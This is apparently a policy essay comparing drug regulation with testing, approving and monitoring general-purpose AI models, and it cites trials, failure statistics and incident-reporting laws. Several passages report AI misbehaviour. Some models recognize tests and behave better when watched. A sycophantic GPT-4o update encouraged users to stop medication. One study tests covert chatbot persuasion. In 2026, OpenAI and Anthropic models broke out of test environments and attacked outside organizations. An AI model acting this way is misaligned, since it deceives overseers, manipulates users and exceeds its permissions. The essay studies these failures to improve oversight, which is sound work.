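Health officials have had to look beyond trials. Laboratories compare the genes of viruses from patients and sewage to trace outbreaks, and researchers used what they knew about those genes to design a more stable type 2 vaccine. The new vaccine can still change. PoultryMed's *'Double Recombinant' nOPV2 Variant* (2026) describes a virus found in Uganda that began as the vaccine strain and twice exchanged genetic material with related viruses.

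Antibiotics can also harm people who never took them. An antibiotic kills the bacteria that are vulnerable to it and leaves resistant ones to multiply and spread. The streptomycin trial revealed resistance because patients relapsed, but a patient can recover fully and still pass resistant bacteria to someone outside the trial. Researchers have estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Antibiotics are still worth having, because untreated infections would kill many more people. Doctors limit the damage by testing which drugs a patient's bacteria resist, combining drugs for some diseases, and keeping some drugs in reserve.

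These products fail some of the seven conditions, but society has good reason to use them anyway, so the conditions are not strict requirements. However, officials and doctors compensated for the weakness of trials with surveillance, control over use and considerable knowledge of how viruses and bacteria change. Anyone who cites medicine as a reason to do without explanations must account for the cases in which medicine needed them.

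### Were the precedents picked from successes?

Aspirin and the surviving cathedrals are a biased sample because they are successes. Doctors confidently bled patients for centuries and mostly harmed them, and many badly built churches have left no trace. This objection defeats an argument that rests on aspirin alone. Long use proves little by itself, as the FDA found when it reviewed its older approvals.

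The objection is weaker against the trial system, because researchers have counted its failures too. The study that followed every new drug approved from 2001 to 2010 found very few withdrawals for safety.

The choice of regimes could also be biased, since people remember the ones that worked. Financial stress tests and diesel emissions tests are useful examples of ones that failed. The stress tests did not resemble the coming crisis, and the cars behaved differently under test than on the road, so both failures fit the list of conditions. This is only modest support for the list, because anyone can draw one up to fit cases they already know, and nobody has a complete record of testing regimes to check it against.

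## Randomized trials and pre-release approval for general-purpose AI

Researchers can run a randomized trial on the users of an AI model much as they would on patients. They don't need to understand the model's billions of parameters first, just as researchers could test streptomycin without understanding ribosomes. Trials are much less useful for showing that a model has no rare, dangerous faults, which is what people often mean when they ask for proof that AI is safe.

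### What AI does to its users

Governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but laboratory work also takes manual skill that is hard to learn from text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore studied 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants worked without a teacher or written protocols on tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

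The main outcome, chosen in advance, was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) finished them.

The trial was too small to show that AI was no help. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be or multiplying it by 2.6. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent. Some results suggest that AI may have helped. In the cell-culture task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

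The trial also produced findings that a written test could not have. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA-copying task. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change its users' political views without their knowing. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.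 The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

If the groups were equal in size, a rough calculation that does not adjust for people's earlier opinions puts the effect of covert persuasion between −0.05 and 0.12 standard deviations. The effect could therefore be zero or about three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to that of an open conversation. If the effect is real and the chatbot has enough users, even 1 percentage point could matter in a close election.

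*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with debating champions, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations, and found that the AI was reliably more persuasive. It was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for signs of this power outside experiments and found no evidence of it, which few people would have predicted from the earlier results.

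These results are compatible because people in a persuasion experiment have agreed to sit through an argument, while a chatbot's ordinary users can talk about something else. Drug researchers similarly distinguish efficacy, how well a treatment works under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, how well it works in ordinary use. A regulator worried about elections would learn more from the experiment by Velez and colleagues, although it covers only one policy and eight weeks.

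### Why the results date quickly

Hong and colleagues tested the models of mid-2025 and published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last laboratory session. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, and by July the US government had agreed to a wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The trial can't show how much these newer models would help a novice. Users may also have become better at getting useful answers.

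The trial's design should remain useful after its result is out of date. Another team could give the same tasks to new novices with a newer model and learn from any change since 2025. Medicine does something similar in platform trials, where researchers add and drop treatments under one set of rules, as Britain's RECOVERY trial did for Covid-19. An AI version would need a comparison group that doesn't use AI, which is getting harder to assemble. In the novice trial, the researchers blocked AI on the control group's laptops, but 4 of the 76 still reported using it occasionally, and many internet searches now return an AI-written answer.

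Trials also measure averages, which can be the wrong measure when a single success would be a disaster. Five people completed the core tasks without AI. A government judging the danger of a biological attack would want to know how much AI helps the few most capable and determined people, and a trial of mostly undergraduate volunteers provides little evidence about them.

### A million conversations without a failure

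Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations and the model never tells a user to take a lethal dose of medicine. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million. If people have a billion conversations with the model each day, as many as 3,000 a day could include this failure. The best-estimate formula for zero events, 2/(5n), gives about 400 a day. The developer would need three billion test conversations without a failure to reduce the upper bound to one a day.

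Software engineers faced the same problem long before chatbots. The usual target for the software that controls an airliner was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could demonstrate such a rate by running the software and waiting for it to fail. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and even 10,000 copies running at once would take more than 11 years to reach that total.

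One proposal was to have several teams write the program separately and use the output most versions agreed on. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the two will hardly ever fail together. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that no feasible amount of testing could establish this independence. In an earlier experiment, programmers working separately had made mistakes that caused their programs to fail on the same inputs, another case of common-cause failure.

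Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how confident a clean record should make people. In their simplest case, someone begins with almost no information about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

P = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and only a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000. Other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about part of the program, can justify more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could close a gap of several powers of ten.

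Airliner software has had a good record overall, so a failure rate may be low even if nobody can demonstrate it in advance. But the officials who approve this software rely heavily on evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. Regulators can't get the same assurance from an AI developer, because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line.

### Cheap tests and their limits

AI developers can test their products much faster and more cheaply than drug companies and aircraft makers can. A test conversation may take only seconds, and a developer can run thousands at once or repeat one with a single word changed. A company that serves a billion conversations a day has enough computers to run a billion tests in a day. If each test cost one cent, three billion would cost $30 million, far less than it usually costs to develop a new drug.

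Someone would still have to grade the three billion answers. No staff could read that many, so the developer would probably use another model. That model might miss failures, and if it wrongly flagged 1 good answer in 10,000, people would have about 300,000 false alarms to check.

A bigger difficulty is making the tests resemble later use. Developers can draw test prompts from old conversations, but people give new models longer tasks and make requests they never made of the old ones. And if a developer generates a million prompts from five templates, the prompts aren't independent, so the effective sample size is closer to five than to a million.

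Deliberate misuse makes the problem worse, because attackers search for prompts that work and share them. A weakness that ordinary users would encounter once in a billion conversations may then appear thousands of times a day. Even an attacker with no skill can succeed by repeating a request. If it gets a forbidden answer 1 time in 10,000, sending it 10,000 times gives a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

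Some models can also recognize tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

There is evidence that this recognition changes what models do. Later in 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions such as withholding important information from users. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers altered how much of this appeared in the reasoning and found that greater awareness of a test made covert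 actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognizing the tests.

Anthropic reported similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test and then behaved unusually well. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. These measurements are from models more than a year old, and there is little reason to expect more capable models to be worse at recognizing tests.

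Suppose a model recognizes 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them. Of a million tests without a failure, only 10,000 are then informative. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 per million to 3 per 10,000, or 300,000 failures a day in the earlier example. If the model recognizes every test, as Volkswagen's software was meant to, the tests provide no bound at all.

### Forecasting rare failures

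*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to learn more from tests that a model passes. A model's answers vary by chance, so a request that it refuses in one test might still get a dangerous answer 1 time in a million. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by sending the request many times or, for a particular answer, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. In an ordinary test, the model would probably refuse both a request with a chance of 1 in 10,000 and one with a chance of 1 in a billion, although the first is 100,000 times as likely to get a dangerous answer.

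The researchers use the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast the riskiest in a much larger set. They assume that, for large n, the elicitation probability p of the riskiest request among n follows

−log p = C × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest requests in the test. In the invented example below, a developer has tested 1,000 requests and extrapolates to 100,000.

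| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of requests rises tenfold. The forecast continues this pattern, giving about 10⁻²·⁷ and then 10⁻¹·⁸ for the next two tenfold increases. Even if the model refuses every request in the test, the developer has reason to expect that 100,000 user requests will include one that works about 1 time in 60.

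Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the actual result 72 per cent of the time, but some forecasts were badly wrong, and the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

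Code committees extrapolate snow loads in much the same way, and the formula that Jones and colleagues use corresponds to the medium tail in the snow-load example. AI researchers can check their forecasts by sending another 90,000 requests, whereas nobody can wait 1,000 winters to check a snow-load forecast. But the method has been accurate only over increases of up to about a thousandfold, and going from a thousand tests to a billion conversations is a millionfold increase.

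The method also relies on later requests coming from the same source as the test requests. It doesn't account for attackers who learn from their failures or models that behave differently in tests. Researchers must also know which behaviour to look for. The method still has practical uses within those limits. For example, Jones and colleagues showed that forecasts can help a developer decide which automated attackers to give more computing power.

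### Who should have to prove safety

On 6 October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, proposed on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, describes this as an FDA-style approval system. Hinton said that a company can't just invent a drug and sell it, and that the work needed to satisfy the FDA costs about a billion dollars, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He thinks AI should face at least that kind of requirement.

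Hinton had heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese report. The report presents the proposal mainly as a change in who has to prove what. Companies now tend to decide for themselves when a model is ready, release it, and fix problems as they appear. They do sometimes hold a model back, and IT之家 notes that OpenAI had just shelved its newest one over doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions.

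Neither AI companies nor drug companies can prove safety if that means proving that rare failures are absent. The FDA accepts trials that will probably miss a reaction affecting 1 patient in 10,000. It asks for evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use.

To learn about particular dangers, a regulator could still require a trial like the one in the biology laboratory, attacks on the model by independent testers, and records of how the company trained and tested it. The AI Now Institute argues that documentation duties like the FDA's would be a major advance on their own, because AI companies face so little accountability now. It also warns that an agency's funding can make it too dependent on the industry it regulates. The FDA has this problem, since company fees pay for much of its drug review.

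### The case against approval

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that approval before release favours the largest companies. They can pay for lawyers and compliance staff and survive a delay, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often can't. The article's example is the drug industry, where mainly large companies get through the FDA's process.

Exempting small developers would reduce this problem. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or delay dangerous releases. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A start-up would fall well below those limits. But a small company can sometimes make a powerful model by modifying one that a large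 company has released, and a regulator would then have to decide whether the exemption applies.

Delay also harms the public. Patients die while waiting for a good drug, and a model that finds flaws in software can't help anyone repair them until it is approved. A long review makes less sense for AI than for drugs, because a model may be replaced within months, while doctors prescribe a useful drug for decades. But a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the case for approval before release is strongest for open models and for dangers that nobody could reverse.

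The article also objects that an approval system for tools that generate speech looks like prior restraint, or censorship before publication, which the US Constitution rarely allows. Such a system might still be lawful. When the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film-licensing system in 1965, it indicated that film licensing could be lawful if the censor had to justify a ban promptly in court. Courts have not settled how far these protections apply to AI models.

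### An American gate without published rules

The US government already decides when some AI models reach the public, although no law requires a licence. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced available. The order was explicitly not intended to create mandatory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the company had permission for a wide release.

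Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* on the legal site Lawfare, calls this a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so Conner could not establish which models it covers or who has access to it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump, Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, however, reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

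The legal basis is weak too. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review describes export-control law as poorly suited to withdrawing a model. The administration could in principle have put the models on the official list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created the relevant category.

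The American system meets only half of Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, because it has something close to a veto but no published tests. A drug company knows that it must show effectiveness in well-controlled studies, so it pays for them. An AI company that doesn't know what the government wants to see has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with officials than to run an expensive trial. Conner also points out, in an article for the Center for American Progress, that secrecy would make it easy to favour one company over a rival. But Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and asks Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

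### Amodei's plan

In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a more detailed system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists another of the plan's principles, that outside evaluators should work inside the companies with access like that of employees.

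The plan covers more than release because a model can do harm while only its developer is using it. Evaluators inside a company could help with some of the weaknesses of testing by checking whether test prompts resemble real use and watching how a model behaves in ordinary work rather than in tests. They would also notice more easily than an outside agency if the company reported only its favourable results.

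The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be long enough for some trials but not others. The biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, so researchers could repeat it in that time if they had already recruited participants and prepared equipment. They could not find out whether a year of using a chatbot makes people lonelier. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the rules, since his company is one of the few that could easily afford to comply.

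### Approval without trials

The FDA already approves AI-enabled medical devices, most of which reach the market without a randomized trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every such device that the agency had authorized by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness, and 28 mainly measured accuracy or another stand-in for patient outcomes. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and only three of the trials. An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 6 randomized trials among the reports for 691 devices.

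Most of these devices needed no such trial because their makers used a legal route called 510(k), which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The older device may have qualified the same way, and Abulibdeh and colleagues complain that gaps in the evidence carry over from one device to the next.

Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. If software measures a tumour as accurately as a radiologist, and doctors know how to treat a tumour of that size, a trial might add little. Accuracy is a poorer guide when a tool changes whom doctors treat. A more sensitive scan may find many small tumours that would never have caused harm, and patients may have needless surgery. The researchers also acknowledge that the FDA receives unpublished reports about devices, so a lack of published trials doesn't prove a lack of oversight. But doctors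 can't use unpublished evidence to judge whether a device helps their patients.

Drug companies run large trials because the law demands that kind of evidence. A law that merely required approval for AI models might produce something closer to the 510(k) process for medical devices. Developers update models so often that a regulator would be under pressure to accept a new version if it performed about as well as the last one. Small declines could then add up. If each version were 2 per cent less reliable than the one before, which a modest test could easily miss, the tenth update would leave the model about 18 per cent less reliable than the original. Statisticians call this problem biocreep when it occurs in drug trials that aim only to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. A regulator could limit it by comparing every version with the same early model, as well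 as with the previous one.

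## Adverse-event reporting for general-purpose AI

Drug trials can miss rare harms. Regulators can still approve medicines based on those trials, partly because doctors and patients report such harms later. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require AI developers to file reports too. The two American laws cover only extreme events, so they leave out nearly all the harms a chatbot might do to a single user.

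### What developers must report

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

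- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

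The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Deception is the only event on the list that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. If a chatbot persuaded one user to stop taking a necessary medicine and the user died, the developer would probably not have to report the death.

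The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can share the reports with other parts of government, but the state's public-records law exempts them from disclosure, so researchers can't search them as they can the FDA's drug reports. From January 2027 the office must give the governor and the legislature an anonymized summary each year. The law sets a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but only for developers with revenue above $500 million.

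New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that rewrote it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of an incident almost word for word. The main difference is the 72-hour deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer either decides that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the public can't see them either. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

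The European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The death of the user who stopped taking medicine could therefore count. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of 2 days for disrupted infrastructure,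 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Officials must generally keep the reports confidential.

### The case for reporting

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on regulating AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an adverse-event reporting system in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Their best argument is that a regulator who collects reports doesn't need to list possible harms in advance. They also expect reporting to cost companies little, since companies have to act only when an event occurs. Agencies could often act on the reports under their existing powers, without new AI laws.

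Processing adverse-event reports can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. They also expect under-reporting, as in medicine, and think reporting works best for risks that companies themselves want to fix.

They recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that trivial reports don't bury the important ones. That limit conflicts with their main argument, since in 1957 nobody would have listed missing limbs as a reportable drug reaction. Drug regulators avoid the problem by setting narrow criteria only for companies' urgent reports, while doctors and patients can report any suspected harm. SB 53 also lets the public report,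 but only the same extreme events that developers must report.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This exemption seems unwise, because reporting is meant to reveal what the tests missed. Drug companies must still report adverse events even though they test extensively before release.

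### From one complaint to a pattern

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe a system for reporting the ordinary harms that the American laws leave out. Anyone affected by a particular AI product, including a user's family, could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time, look for patterns, and take some agreed action when one appeared. Dai and colleagues know of no such system in mainstream use for AI. Most existing databases of AI incidents collect news stories about many products, and these are too varied to show how any one model behaves.

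Combining the reports matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards customers' complaints to their banks, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which a pattern in the complaints led to enforcement or a new law. With Covid-19 vaccines, by contrast, researchers used combined reports to establish that the extra risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, was concentrated in young men, which the doctors who described the first cases had been unable to see.

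AI differs from medicine at every step between a report and a remedy:

| Step | Medicines | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A patient who took a product | One answer, one conversation or months of use |
| Report | Doctors, patients and companies report suspected harms | Developers must report extreme events; users mostly complain to the company or online |
| Denominator | Often a rough estimate of how many people took the drug | The developer's own logs, if it hosts the model |
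| Signal | One harm makes up an unusual share of a drug's reports | One fault becomes more common in complaints or logs, ideally counted by version |
| Cause | Doctors review the cases, then researchers compare users with non-users | Engineers repeat the request on old and new versions; harm to people still needs a comparison group |
| Remedy | A warning, a restriction or withdrawal | A return to the old version within days, but no recall of downloaded copies |

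### What the logs add

Suppose 30 people complain that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. A regulator with 30 reports about a drug would have only a rough idea of how many people had used it. The chatbot's developer can search its logs. It might find 2 million conversations about the painkiller that month and have another model check the answers. If 600 contained the dangerous dose, the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, and 95 per cent of the failures went unreported.

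The developer can also investigate the cause much faster. Doctors can rarely ask a patient to take a suspected drug again, but engineers can send the same question to the chatbot a thousand times, and then to the previous version, without putting anyone at risk.

But the logs end when the conversation does, so they contain the 600 bad answers and no record of whether anyone took the dose. Doctors see the injured patients but don't know how many people were exposed. Linking chat logs to medical records would solve both problems, but many people would object to the loss of privacy.

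Privacy limits the use of logs in other ways. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. For other customers, developers can study groups of conversations without having staff read each one. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups similar transcripts and has Claude, the company's model, label each group.

Nobody has complete logs for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host these models could publish how often people download or query them. That would help, but download counts don't show how many people use a model, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a business with a million customers.

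Frequent updates also make signals harder to find. If a version handles 50 million conversations a day and has a fault that harms someone in 1 of every 10 million, the fault harms five people a day. If 6 per cent of them report it, a version that lasts a week generates about two reports, fewer than the three required by the usual screening rule for drugs. Analysts could pool reports from several versions, but they would have to assume that all of them had the fault.

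The hardest problem is that the developer controls the evidence. Dai and colleagues point out that a developer running its own reporting system has the most information and can fix the model directly, but can also ignore what it finds. An outside body can pressure the developer through the press or the courts, but may know little beyond the reports.

A regulator could borrow the method of Sentinel, the FDA's network of medical records, and send developers a query to run on their own logs. The developers would return only totals, including the numbers of failures and conversations. However, Sentinel's partners are insurers and health systems with little stake in any one drug. An AI developer would be checking its own product, so an outside auditor would have to confirm that the logs were complete.

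Users can also collect evidence without the company's help. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers installed a browser extension from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to record which YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, especially for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

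### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised and agreed with users far too readily. Dai and colleagues report that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

The company had tested the update on a small share of users before the full release. It reported that these users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The fault was a tendency to please users, so their approval was a poor way to detect it.

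Reports succeeded here because the fault was easy to see and affected nearly everyone. A single reply could show it, many of the replies were funny, and likes and reposts on X combined the complaints. OpenAI could also reverse the change on its own servers, without asking users to do anything. Dai and colleagues call it lucky that the fault was of a kind that spreads well online. If the model had instead given bad advice only to people with a rare disease, the fault would probably have lasted much longer.

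### Harms that resemble ordinary life

Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long conversations with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the April update, so withdrawing the update could not have fully solved the problem. National magazines reported the cases, but no equally quick fix followed. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because individual stories are weaker evidence of a general fault than thousands of similar screenshots.

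These reports are also much harder to interpret. People developed delusions and depression before chatbots existed, just as people had heart attacks before the painkiller rofecoxib. If chatbots make delusions and depression slightly more common, no family can tell whether a chatbot caused its own case.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users were in distress. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Neither figure measures how many people the chatbot harmed. About 1 in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, and some of the people OpenAI counted may have benefited from talking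 to the chatbot.

Signs this rare are also hard to count. Suppose software that searches for signs of psychosis catches every real case but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 800,000 people by mistake, more than the 560,000 real cases.

Developers could still learn a lot by experiment. To reliably detect a rise from 0.150 to 0.155 per cent in the share of users who have suicidal conversations each week, OpenAI would need to randomly assign about 10 million people to a new version and as many to the old one. No drug company could run a trial that large, but OpenAI, with 800 million users, could enrol enough people in a day. Across all its users, that rise would mean 40,000 more people a week. The experiment would show only whether the new version was worse than the old one, though, and both might be harmful.

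Trials of chatbot use are much smaller. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

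Slow changes of opinion are even less likely to produce reports. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot covertly argued against people's views for eight weeks, and opinion moved by about 1 percentage point. People whose opinions shift this way have no injury to report and probably think the new view is their own. Researchers can at least use public posts to detect changes in how people use chatbots. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum which found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, but forum posts can't establish how common such use is or whether it harms people.

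### The agents that got out

The events of summer 2026 were closer to what the new laws are meant to cover. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a separate case, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

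Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who or what had attacked it. A doctor who suspects a drug can look up what the patient was taking, but the victim of an AI agent may be unable to identify the model, or even to tell that the attacker was not a person, unless the developer comes forward.

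*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several indications that its models were escaping their test environments. Safety engineers call such events near misses, and SB 53 does not generally require developers to report them. It probably didn't require a report of the breach either. The breach caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company in the sense the law describes.

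Aviation handles near misses better. NASA collects confidential reports of them for the aviation regulator, so pilots can admit a mistake without reporting it directly to the agency that licenses them.

European officials responded slowly to the disclosures. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

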